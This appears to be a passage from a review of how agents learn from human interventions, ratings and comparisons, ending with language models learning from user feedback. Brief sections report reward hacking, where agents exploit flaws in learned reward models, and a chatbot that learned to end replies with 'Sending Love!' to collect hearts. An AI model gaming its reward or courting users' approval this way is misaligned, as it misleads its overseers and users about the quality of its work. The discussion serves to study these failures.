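Zhu and colleagues' method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), asks the teacher how late each takeover was. People are poor at giving exact numbers, so there are only four levels:

| Level | State of the agent at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | It has made a minor mistake |
| 2 | It has made a serious mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within 10 steps |
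| 3 | It will fail unless the teacher acts immediately |
| 4 | It has already crashed, or the teacher can no longer save it |

The program uses the level as an estimate of the teacher's threshold and compares stretches of driving that led to a takeover with stretches that did not. If one stretch ended in a takeover at level 3 and another passed without one when the threshold was 2, the first must have accumulated more than 3 units of error and the second no more than 2, so the first was worse. If the takeover came at level 1 and the threshold for the other stretch was 3, the program does not rank them, because a teacher with the higher threshold might have let worse driving pass.

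From these pairs the program learns a cost for every action. If the learned costs of two stretches add up to C₁ and C₂, the model's probability that the first is worse is

e^C₁ / (e^C₁ + e^C₂).

With total costs of 3 and 1, that probability is 88 per cent. Training adjusts the costs to make the known comparisons as probable as possible. Comparisons alone did not constrain the costs enough, so Zhu and colleagues also altered the teacher's actions by random amounts and trained the model to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of the change. Finally, they trained the policy to copy the teacher wherever the teacher had acted and to keep the predicted cost low everywhere, including in the steps before a takeover.

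Human teachers supervised the agent in three simulated driving tasks. In the table, "ended early" means the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side. The clip comparisons come from a separate method that required at least as many comparisons as there were interventions.

| Task and measure | HG-DAgger | Spencer and colleagues' method | Clip comparisons | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, distance | 510 | 130 | 513 | 928 |
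| Motorway, ended early | 85% | 100% | 83% | 34% |
| Roundabout, completed | 61% | 61% | 65% | 72% |
| Roundabout, ended early | 36% | 30% | 32% | 24% |
| Junction, completed | 52% | 48% | 51% | 51% |
| Junction, ended early | 45% | 44% | 46% | 40% |

The large gain on the motorway took more than 2,200 interventions. Part of it came from extra drives with no teacher, in which the program gave every crash level 4. Without those drives, LfDI covered 833 units and ended early half the time, which is still much better than the alternatives. The teachers' ratings also helped, since the distance fell to 706 units when the program used a preset level for each takeover instead.

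The delays in these tasks were partly staged, since Zhu and colleagues gave the teachers a target threshold that rose as the agent improved. They report that real delays also occurred. On the humanoid, after 150 interventions by the expert program, LfDI reached a reward of 3,863, compared with 3,739 for clip comparisons and 3,344 for HG-DAgger. LfDI's lead over clip comparisons is small, given that the program stepped in according to the same rule that LfDI assumes.

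### Do people follow the rule?

LfDI assumes that errors build up before a person acts, and that the person then acts well. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, also model how interventions occur, so that the agent can learn both from steps where the person intervenes and from steps where they don't. They report that a few interventions can be enough to learn a policy. Whether such models work with real teachers depends on how those teachers behave.

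*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The quality of the arm's latest action was almost the same whether or not people stepped in, but takeovers came after progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. This supports the idea of a window. However, the study describes participants as stepping in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were told to do this, the result partly reflects their instructions.

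In new data, a model based on stalled progress predicted 61 per cent of the moments when people stepped in, compared with 45 per cent for a model based on the latest action. But only 17.5 per cent of the interventions that the stalled-progress model predicted actually happened, so it left much of the timing unexplained.

The corrections were also worse than LfDI assumes. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated that people's actions during takeovers implied a time to the goal 3.16 times as long as the best action would have allowed, compared with 1.91 times for their demonstrations. In 30 per cent of takeovers, the arm ended further from success than it began. People had to start from whatever awkward position the robot had reached, which may explain some of the difference between takeovers and demonstrations.

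Q-OIL therefore uses takeovers as hints about what to try. The agent learns mainly from whether it completes the task, and gets a small bonus for actions the teacher took. Because an agent values an action partly by what follows it, this bonus could also reward the mistake that brought the teacher in. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a bonus of 0.5, that mistake would gain 0.45 in value, and the agent could learn to get stuck. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of value. The agent chooses actions using an estimate that includes the bonus, but the value of later steps comes from one that leaves it out.

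A two-armed robot trained with Q-OIL to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack succeeded in half of 30 attempts, after the teacher took over 17 times during training. With a similar method that lacked the bonus, the teacher took over 36 times and the robot never succeeded. The teacher controlled the robot for 18 per cent of the training steps with Q-OIL and 25 per cent with the other method. Teegavarapu and colleagues call this a reduction in human effort, but the figures do not include the time the teacher spent watching.

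### Letting the robot call for help

If the robot decides when it needs help, the teacher can do other work in the meantime. The teacher then has to stop that work, reach the controls and understand the situation before each intervention. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure the total burden as

L × C + D,

where C is the number of switches between robot and human control, L is the time each switch takes, and D is the number of actions the teacher performs. Each intervention involves two switches. Ten interventions of two actions each take 20L + 20 units of time, while two interventions of ten actions take 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as ten actions, the totals are 220 and 60, although the teacher performs 20 actions either way.

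An earlier system, SafeDAgger, predicts how far the robot's next action would differ from the teacher's. It calls the teacher when the predicted difference exceeds a threshold and takes control back as soon as the prediction falls below it. LazyDAgger takes control back only when the actual difference, which it can measure because the teacher is acting, falls below a second, lower threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.1, and the differences over five steps are 0.6, 0.45, 0.55, 0.3 and 0.05. SafeDAgger calls the teacher twice, at the first and third steps. LazyDAgger calls the teacher once, at the first step, and takes control back at the fifth.

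When a person helped a real robot smooth, align and fold a cloth, LazyDAgger succeeded in eight of ten trials and SafeDAgger in two. LazyDAgger made 21 switches and SafeDAgger 53, but the person performed more actions with LazyDAgger (43 against 34). By the formula, LazyDAgger burdened the person less if a switch took longer than about 0.28 of an action. In three simulated tasks with a program as the teacher, it made 46 to 79 per cent fewer switches, but in two of them it saved time only if a switch took longer than 4.3 actions in one and 7.6 in the other. Longer interventions are therefore most useful when the teacher is busy elsewhere, and may add to the burden on someone already at the controls.

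*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the designer set a budget for how often the robot calls for help. The robot decides when to call by estimating novelty and risk. It measures novelty by the disagreement among several copies of its policy, much as Kelly and colleagues did, and risk as one minus the estimated chance of completing the task. Risk matters because a familiar situation can still be difficult. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* similarly reports that people tend to take over when a robot struggles to enter a bottleneck and to hand back control once it is through.

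With a budget of 1 per cent, the robot calls for help when novelty or risk is higher than in 99 per cent of the situations it has met before. Since either test can trigger a call, the total can approach twice the budget. In one experiment, novelty triggered calls on 1.15 per cent of steps and risk on 0.79 per cent. The thresholds are also relative, so a robot that performs its task well may keep calling about the situations it rates as most novel or risky, even when none of them is dangerous.

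After training to place a ring over a peg in simulation, the ThriftyDAgger robot succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for the HG-DAgger robot. Hoque and colleagues conclude that the ThriftyDAgger robot chose moments for human intervention that were at least as informative as those an expert would choose. But each intervention lasted longer. Not counting the initial demonstrations, ThriftyDAgger used about 4,150 human actions and HG-DAgger about 1,700, so ThriftyDAgger's higher success rate may simply come from more data.

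### One person, several robots

Robots' calls for help matter more when one person supervises several robots. Hoque and colleagues asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots doing the ring task. With the three systems that call for help, people played a card-matching game between calls, while with HG-DAgger they had no game and watched all three robots. The table gives averages for sessions of 350 steps.

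| System | Interventions | Human actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | No game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

ThriftyDAgger's robots completed 80 per cent more tasks than either of the next best systems, and people found 58 per cent more pairs than with LazyDAgger. Participants also reported less frustration and mental load with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. Hoque and colleagues suggest that HG-DAgger was hard because people had to monitor three robots at once that never called for help, and that SafeDAgger was hard because it interrupted people so often.

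In larger fleets, several robots may need help at once. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives each robot a priority score and sends the next free person to the robot with the highest score. Its best rule puts stuck robots first, then robots that are unsure what to do, then robots at risk of getting stuck. Early in training, however, it leaves stuck robots waiting so that people spend their time teaching instead of resetting robots that will soon fail again. All the robots learn from each intervention.

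The study judges such rules by their return on human effort:

(M / N) × total reward / (1 + human time),

where M is the number of people and N the number of robots. In simulations with 100 robots and 10 programs as teachers, the best rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. With two real people and four robot arms pushing blocks, it also came out ahead, but only by a small margin. One likely reason is that people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes. The robot then appears unsure in situations where any of those pushes would do, and it calls for help it doesn't need.

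Fleet-DAgger also assumes that people understand each robot's situation perfectly and can move between robots instantly. The shortest intervention in the simulations lasted five steps. If a person needed another five steps to find out what was wrong, they could help only five robots in the time they would otherwise have helped ten. People may need longer to understand a robot they have not been watching.

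### Watching or waiting for a call

A person who watches can catch errors that the robot doesn't recognise. A robot that calls for help frees the person from watching, but it can fail without calling, as happened in both of LazyDAgger's failures with the cloth. In the ring task, Hoque and colleagues also tested the trained robots with a person available to help. Robots supervised by a watching person succeeded in all 20 attempts, and so did those using ThriftyDAgger. Robots using SafeDAgger succeeded in 17 and those using LazyDAgger in 11. A good method for deciding when to call can therefore match a watching person, at least on a short task with one robot, but a poor one leaves the person unaware of many failures.

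The choice between having a person watch the agent and having the agent call for help depends partly on how much harm a missed error does. LazyDAgger assumes that the robot can pause while it waits for the teacher. That is reasonable for folding cloth, where a robot that fails to call for help usually just has to start again. A car on a motorway can't stop and wait, and if it calls when danger is already close, the teacher has no time to understand the situation. Someone therefore has to watch the car, even though people watch less reliably as the car improves.

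A system can also combine the two designs. In Confidence-Based Autonomy, an earlier system described by Kelly and colleagues, the robot could request help and the teacher could also step in unasked. Suppose a robot calls for help in time on 80 per cent of its serious errors, and an attentive person catches 90 per cent of them. If their misses are independent, only 2 per cent of serious errors get past both. But a teacher who relies on the calls may watch less carefully. If that person catches only half of the errors that the robot misses, 10 per cent of all serious errors get through, the same as with an attentive person and no calls. The card-game study can't show how much less carefully people watch when they rely on calls, because its participants were not supposed to watch between calls.

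## How can learning continue after the teacher stops?

A person who watches an agent or answers its requests has to be available for as long as the agent needs help. The agent can instead learn a model of the teacher's judgements while the teacher is present. After the teacher leaves, it can keep learning from that model, from the programmed task reward if there is one, or from both.

TAMER learns a model of the teacher's feedback, Ĥ(s, a), for action a in state s. Its agents learn quickly, but they ignore the task reward, so they level off and ordinary reinforcement learning often overtakes them. An agent that used both the feedback and the task reward could start fast and still keep improving.

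### Adding the model to a task reward

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight ways of using both signals in Mountain Car. They took the models left behind by two of their 19 earlier teachers, one typical and one the best, and used each to guide a standard learning algorithm for 500 attempts. Two of the eight methods matter most for later work:

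reward shaping: R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + w Ĥ(s, a)
action biasing: choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + w Ĥ(s, a)

R is the task reward, and Q is the agent's estimate of the total future reward. The weight w shrinks by 2 per cent after each attempt, so after 100 attempts it is 13 per cent of its starting value. Reward shaping adds predicted approval to the reward the agent learns from, whereas action biasing uses it only to influence which action the agent tries, so the estimates still come from the task reward alone.

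Action biasing earned the most reward over the 500 attempts with both models. It worked best when the agent's initial estimates were low. If they start too high, every action looks worse once the agent has tried it. The agent tries the teacher's preferred actions most, so those soon look worse than the rest.

Reward shaping and action biasing differ most clearly after the teacher leaves. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* (Knox, Setapen and Stone, 2011), two of the authors taught for ten attempts each time, starting after 0, 20 or 60 attempts. Both methods improved the agent during teaching, but with reward shaping, performance collapsed within 50 attempts of the teacher's departure and took about 100 attempts to recover. Performance did not collapse with action biasing.

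Knox and colleagues blame the algorithm's learning method, which updates each estimate partly from the estimates for later steps, so predicted approval gradually spreads through all of them. This could bring back the "positive circuits" problem, now caused by a model of the absent teacher. Each step in Mountain Car gives a reward of −1, and the shaping weight could be as high as 10. At that weight, any step with a predicted judgement above 0.1 brings a net gain, so the car could collect more reward by never reaching the goal.

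Action biasing also worked with bad models. Some models, when followed alone, sent the car into endless loops from certain starting points. Agents that combined these models with the task reward still averaged between −99 and −103 per attempt, almost the same as agents with sound models.

In a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) again found that guiding the choice of action worked better than changing the reward. Reward shaping made no significant difference in that task, even at its best setting. Designers still use it; for instance, *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a weighted human reward to the task reward.

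### DQN-TAMER

Arakawa and colleagues applied action biasing to neural networks. Their agent, DQN-TAMER, trains one network to estimate future task reward, as in a standard algorithm called a deep Q-network (DQN), and another to predict the teacher's judgements, as in Deep TAMER. It takes the action with the highest value of

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h Ĥ(s, a).

Both weights start at 1. The agent multiplies α_h by 0.9999 at every step, which halves it about every 6,900 steps, so the teacher's influence eventually disappears.

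In the main tests, the teacher was the program described earlier, which gave late and irregular signals. DQN-TAMER had no access to the true delays and treated delays of zero, one and two steps as equally likely. Arakawa and colleagues compared it with Deep TAMER, an ordinary DQN, and a DQN that added each signal to the reward for the step in which it arrived. They used the maze and a taxi game in which the agent has to collect and deliver a passenger.

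Adding the signals to the reward helped the DQN learn the maze when there was no delay, but with delay the agent did about as well as one with no teacher. This is unsurprising, since with delay 70 per cent of the signals arrived after the agent had taken another action.

In another test, the teacher left after 30 attempts. Deep TAMER stopped improving because it had no other source of reward. DQN-TAMER continued to improve and did best in both tasks. Its advantage over Deep TAMER mostly shows the value of having a task reward, so the comparison with the two DQN agents, which also had that reward, is more informative.

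The fading weight matters because this teacher ignores walls when it measures the distance to the goal. It therefore approves of a step into a dead end that lies nearer the goal and disapproves of the first step of a detour. Suppose the dead end wastes two steps, which reduces the task reward by 0.02, and the predicted judgements are +1 for the dead end and −1 for the detour. Even with perfect estimates of task reward, and leaving aside its occasional random moves, the agent will choose the detour only when 2α_h is less than 0.02, which takes about 46,000 steps. A faster decay would correct the mistake sooner but would also discard good advice sooner, and the designer has to choose the rate without knowing how good the teacher is.

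*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) suggests the opposite schedule for feedback decoded from brain signals, starting with a low weight so that the agent explores and raising it later. In its experiments, a fixed weight of 0.7 gave higher returns than 0.4, but the rising schedule is only a proposal. A rising weight makes sense while reliable feedback keeps arriving, and a falling one when the feedback is getting old.

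Arakawa and colleagues also had a real person train a small robot car in a physical maze through facial expressions. The software mistook approval for disapproval, or the reverse, about 15 per cent of the time, but the car still learned. This demonstration had no comparison, so the evidence about learning after the teacher stops comes from a simulated teacher that stopped giving feedback on schedule.

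### GUIDE: a stand-in for the teacher

In GUIDE, people rate an agent by hovering a mouse pointer over a scale. For the first ten minutes, the agent adds each rating to the task reward, while a second network learns to predict the ratings from what the agent sees and does. For the next ten minutes, this network supplies the ratings in the person's place, so GUIDE never fades the signal out.

GUIDE uses reward shaping, the method that collapsed in Mountain Car, and also gives heavy weight to future rewards (γ = 0.99). It probably avoided collapse partly because of the scale of its rewards. In two of its three tasks, finding treasure in a maze and catching an opponent in hide-and-seek, the agent loses 1 point per step and earns 10 for success. The teacher's ratings run from −1 to +1, so even the highest rating only cancels the step penalty, and the agent has no reason to put off finishing.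 The stand-in also keeps the human part of the reward from stopping suddenly.

Zhang and colleagues tested GUIDE with 50 people who had no training in the tasks. In Bowling, it did only slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning. In the two maze tasks, it beat ordinary reinforcement learning by a wide margin, and its success rate was up to 40 points above that of an improved version of Deep TAMER. Part of the benefit came from better exploration. In the treasure-hunting task, agents that had received two minutes of feedback uncovered the maze faster than untaught ones, but by the end of training both groups explored about equally fast.

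The experiment gives little evidence about the stand-in itself, because the later gains could come mostly from the head start that people gave. Zhang and colleagues looked at the stand-in's predictions for new stretches of play, but they report no measure of its accuracy. A better test would split the agents after ten minutes, with half continuing with the stand-in and half with the task reward alone.

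Results also varied with the teacher. Before teaching, everyone took six short tests of skills such as reacting quickly, rotating shapes in their head and recognising a maze from a video. Agents taught by the 15 people with the best scores did better than the average for all 50, and the two tests of mental rotation and fitting shapes together were the best predictors. The size of the overall link between test scores and agent performance is unknown, because the published correlation is 7.522 and a correlation cannot exceed 1. People who scored well may also have been paying more attention that day, which would have helped with both the tests and the teaching.

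### Pref-GUIDE: comparisons instead of ratings

A model that stands in for the teacher by predicting their ratings learns their changing standards along with their preferences. Ji and Chen compared near-identical stretches of play at least 100 steps apart in the GUIDE recordings and found that the same person often rated them very differently. They attribute this to rising expectations. Inattention or a wrong assumption about the teacher's delay could also explain the differences, and the evidence would be stronger if the ratings had moved in a consistent direction.

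A teacher's rising expectations could seriously harm learning, because good behaviour tends to come late, when the teacher is strictest. In this invented example, the teacher always rates exploring 0.4 higher than standing still, but lowers both ratings by 0.6 during the session.

| | Standing still | Exploring |
|---|---|---|
| Early rating | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Late rating | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Share of examples that come early | 90% | 10% |
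| Average rating | 0.14 | 0.06 |

A network that learns the average ratings will score standing still higher than exploring. Pref-GUIDE avoids this by comparing only ratings from the same five-second window, where exploring is rated higher both early and late. If two ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, it records a tie. It then fits a reward model to the comparisons.

The conversion increases the amount of data without adding information. Because a new window starts at each rating, a ten-minute session with one person produces some 53,600 comparisons, but only about 10,800 distinct pairs.

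The second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, combines the 50 people's reward models. Each model votes on every pair of clips, and the average vote becomes the label. If 30 models prefer the first clip, 10 prefer the second and 10 rate them equal, the label is (30 + 5) / 50 = 0.7, since a tie counts as half a vote. A final model then learns from these labels.

Ji and Chen continued training the agents for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the other tasks, using reward models built from 5 and 10 minutes of feedback. The results depended on who had taught the agents.

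| Teachers | One person's comparisons | Pooled votes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 with the best test scores | Better than GUIDE in all three tasks | Best in all three tasks |
| All 50 | Slightly worse than GUIDE at finding treasure | Best in all three tasks |

In both maze tasks, the pooled model beat a detailed reward function written by experts. Voting also worked better in the mazes than training a single model on everyone's comparisons, although the single model did better in Bowling.

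Pooling made the result almost independent of the teachers' test scores. The 15 people with the lowest scores made up 30 per cent of the group, and their models cast 29 to 30 per cent of the winning votes. Their judgements therefore agreed with the majority about as often as anyone else's, which suggests that noise harmed their individual agents more than mistaken ideas about the task did. But the pooled model needs a total of over eight hours of human time for each maze task. This is practical for a company with many users who can each spare ten minutes, but not for someone teaching a robot at home.

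### Reusing old experience

Methods that learn from comparisons can also learn more from a short session by reusing the agent's past experience. Many agents keep a replay buffer of earlier steps and the reward for each. When the reward comes from a model of the teacher, every new batch of answers changes the model, so the stored rewards become outdated. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* avoided this problem by using algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, but these algorithms need far more experience.

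*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) recalculates every stored reward whenever its reward model changes. If the buffer holds 100,000 steps and the teacher answers 20 questions, the agent can learn from all 100,000 steps again with better rewards, without further answers from the teacher. PEBBLE also lets the agent explore before the first question, rewarding it for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. The first clips the teacher sees therefore show varied behaviour instead of random twitching.

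With a program as the teacher, PEBBLE needed 1,400 comparisons to match an agent that had access to the true reward on three walking and running tasks. The older approach did not match its own true-reward equivalent even with 2,100. At the pace of White and colleagues' participants, 1,400 comparisons would take about two hours and 40 minutes. Lee and colleagues also did the teaching themselves, spending no more than an hour on each behaviour. They taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons and a two-legged one to walk naturally with 200.

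People with less experience may not do as well. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers taught a simulated robot to open a window using at most 400 comparisons between video clips. PEBBLE performed poorly, while an agent that started from a rough hand-written reward and learned only a correction to it succeeded more often. The volunteers could see a score above each clip, so their answers were not purely their own judgement.

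Later systems have kept the recalculation, though its benefit varies. *SENIOR* (2025) combines it with questions about clips that are easy to tell apart. In *LEMUR* (2026), which learns from several teachers with conflicting aims, removing the recalculation reduced performance only modestly, while removing the shared buffer reduced it much more.

PEBBLE reduces the number of answers the teacher has to give, but the teacher still can't leave early because the questions are spread through training. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports that people needed between 22 minutes and an hour to finish answering, including time spent waiting while the agent trained.

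If the clips already exist, the teacher can rate them and leave before training starts. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated clips, and the resulting reward models then trained new agents. The raters put their workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Other researchers can reuse such labels years later. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combined another team's stored labels with new ones from four people. Across seven datasets, the agents scored 75.5 on average with human labels and 78.6 with labels from a program, though on one walking dataset the score dropped from 108 to 91.

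### Behaviour that nobody judged

All these methods assume that the model will still be right when the agent behaves in ways the teacher never saw. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains why this assumption may be wrong. A reward model learns from one range of behaviour, and the agent then changes its behaviour to score well on the model. The model may not predict rewards accurately for the new behaviour, even if it did so for the old.

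The agent's search for high scores also leads it to the model's mistakes. Suppose a model judges 99 of 100 possible routes correctly but gives the highest score to one poor route. The model will usually be right about a randomly chosen route, but an agent that maximises the score will take the poor route every time. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) reported agents exploiting learned rewards in this way in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*.

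Correcting a reward model's known mistakes may not be enough. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an attempt to repair a language model's reward model by retraining it on the exploits found in an earlier run. The retrained reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test data. In the next run, a separate measure of quality again rose and then fell while the predicted reward kept rising, and most of the exploits were new.

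A model that stands in for the teacher can also be wrong about behaviour the teacher did judge. In MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment with the virtual dog, people tended to reward a detour if the dog had been bad before and to punish it if the dog had been good. A model trained on the early ratings of a bad dog would keep rewarding the detour after the dog had learned the direct route. Comparing ratings within five-second windows does not solve this, because an early window contains only early behaviour.

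Pref-GUIDE's results show that the problem need not be severe. Its agents trained for 50 minutes on models built from ten minutes of feedback, and the pooled version continued to outperform the alternatives. But these were short games with a clear measure of success, which would have exposed a failure. In a task without such a measure, the behaviour could get worse without anyone noticing, because the predicted reward could keep rising and the teacher would no longer be watching.

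One safeguard is to limit where the model has influence. Knox and Stone gave Ĥ more weight in kinds of situations where the teacher had given feedback more recently. In their illustration, the weight is 90 per cent of its maximum in a situation like those the teacher has just judged, and 5 per cent in an unfamiliar one. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses a similar idea for robots that learn from interventions. The robot follows the person's example closely only in states where someone has intervened, and only while the person's action has a higher estimated value than its own. For example, the person's action has influence if its estimated value is 8 and the robot's action is at 5, but not once the robot's action also reaches 8.

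Both safeguards rely on the task reward once the teacher's influence fades, so they are of little use when there isn't one. The model then needs new judgements. *EvoHIL* (2026) keeps updating its reward model as people confirm successes, and PEBBLE also collects new judgements by spreading its questions through training. A teacher with only ten minutes might therefore do better to teach for eight at the start and return for two after the agent has practised alone. Neither GUIDE nor Pref-GUIDE tested a return visit.

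## Do the same limits hold for language models that learn from their users?

A language model generates text one piece at a time, and its policy chooses each piece. After training on existing text, it usually learns from paid raters, who judge sample replies. Some companies also train it on users' reactions. There can be millions of users, but they are unpaid and come for an answer or working code, so giving feedback interrupts them.

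Delay causes less trouble with a language model than with a moving car, because the conversation pauses until the user responds and each rating applies to one reply. Users' patience is a much tighter limit. Cobot got almost a fifth of its feedback from one devoted person, whereas a company has to combine small amounts of feedback from many people.

### How many replies get a rating

The share of replies that users rate depends on why they use the chatbot. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a research chatbot whose first users came partly through advertisements. They liked 4 per cent of the larger version's replies and marked another 2.25 per cent as off topic, incorrect or nonsensical.

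People rate responses far less often at work. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used Google's internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers sent about 36,000 messages but clicked thumbs up or thumbs down only about 200 times, on 0.6 per cent of turns. Nam and colleagues attribute this to a lack of motivation to interrupt work. Some people also don't know that they can give feedback. In a survey in *Constraining Participation* (2024), 27 people, about a third of those who answered the question, gave this as their reason for never having done so.

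The lowest figure comes from the Meta AI chatbot, where users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, called a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1 per cent of the chatbot's messages get one. At that rate, a person who receives 20 replies a day would give a heart about once every 50 days.

### Who does the rating

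Few users leave ratings, and those who do are mostly very pleased or very annoyed, so their average is misleading. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system whose estimated satisfaction rose from 34 per cent to 83 per cent after a correction for who had rated it.

Suppose 10,000 replies receive 34 thumbs up and 66 thumbs down. Perhaps 34 per cent of the replies are good, and users rate 1 per cent of good and bad replies alike. Or perhaps 83 per cent are good, and users rate 0.4 per cent of the good replies and 3.9 per cent of the bad ones. Both cases produce the same 100 ratings, so the ratings alone cannot show what share of the replies are good.

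Morandi and Viswanathan therefore add an assumption about how much more readily unhappy users respond than happy ones. In simulations, the plain average missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points, and their corrected estimate missed it by 4 to 13. Versions without a strong assumption missed it by 22 to 33 points. They argue that an operator can work out what to assume from how far thumbs down outnumber thumbs up. But as the example shows, a surplus of thumbs down could also mean that the replies are bad. The 83 per cent figure is an estimate from an earlier filing on the same method, so it doesn't independently check the result.

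The bias doesn't always favour complaints. BlenderBot 3's users gave more likes than the two main complaints combined, perhaps because a thumbs down opened a menu for giving a reason. Meta AI's users tend to give hearts in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and often use them to end a conversation warmly.

### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. They used a million examples, raised the share with a heart to 10 per cent, and counted every reply without one as a zero. This does little harm when the model compares two replies that people are equally likely to react to, but more when it compares replies across topics, since a correct answer about tax may never receive a heart.

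They then trained a chatbot on three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. When the weights were 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively, users gave it 9.7 per cent more hearts than a version trained without the hearts reward. Raising the weight on predicted hearts to 0.3 increased the gain to 28 per cent. Each version answered at least a million prompts, but at a rate of 0.1 per cent, a million prompts yield only about 1,000 hearts, so feedback this rare is useful only to a company with a very large audience.

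The chatbot's tone also became more "positive and bubbly", and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the researchers trained it too strongly to get hearts, it repeatedly ended its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often give hearts as they leave, so a chatbot can apparently get more of them by saying goodbye.

### What users write next

Users who won't click a feedback button will still type a correction, because it gets them a better answer. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations.

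| Type of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.5% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.8% |
| Praise or satisfaction | 1.3% |

Messages with feedback average 272 characters, compared with 725 for a first request. They make up 83 per cent of user messages after the fifth turn. This needn't mean that the replies get worse, because most people who got what they wanted have left by then.

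Nam and colleagues looked only for emotion in the developers' messages. They found it in about 8 per cent of turns, more than 13 times the share of turns with a rating. About seven in eight of the emotional messages were negative. This method misses calm corrections, such as a request to label an axis, which may explain why the figure is so much lower than Jin and colleagues'.

A user's departure is harder to interpret. Developers whose messages were more negative in one four-week period were less likely to use the assistant in the next, but the correlation was only 0.15. Han and colleagues also warn that long-term signals, such as whether a user returns, are difficult to predict from individual replies. If a person stops using a chatbot after 50 conversations, their leaving doesn't show which reply caused it.

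### Is a correction a good lesson for everyone?

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether corrections improve a model. They used conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare chatbots. When a user had criticised a reply, a stronger model wrote a new one, using either the original request alone or both the request and the criticism. Liu and colleagues then trained two smaller models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new replies. The table shows the results for 20,000 WildChat conversations per method, except in the second row, where the models learned directly from praise and criticism. MT-Bench has short questions, and WildBench has longer, more complex ones.

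| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praise and criticism as approval and disapproval | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New replies where users had complained, ignoring the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New replies where users had complained, using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

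Using the complaints gave the best results on the short questions, but on the long ones it did worse than ignoring the complaints. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, which needs no feedback. Praise was also unreliable. Some users praised the chatbot for going along with harmful requests, so a model that learns from praise alone may learn to go along with such requests more often.

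Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints teach a model to guess at unspoken wishes, which hurts when the request is already precise. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give an example of how this could happen. A user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The correction is sound, but a model that learns from it may start giving vegan recipes to everyone. A language model classified only 48 per cent of the real feedback in their sample as applying to all users who might ask the same question.

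Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only that part and had two models revise the criticised replies, with and without the feedback. They also took 500 good replies and made four faulty versions of each, for instance by changing a command to delete every user account instead of only the inactive ones.

| Replies that resolved the problem | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
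| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The results for planted errors are more convincing than those for real complaints. The test for real complaints was whether the new reply addressed the complaint, which only one of the two versions had seen. The automatic scores for real complaints also agreed poorly with a human check, with a kappa of 0.24 compared with 0.81 for planted errors (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

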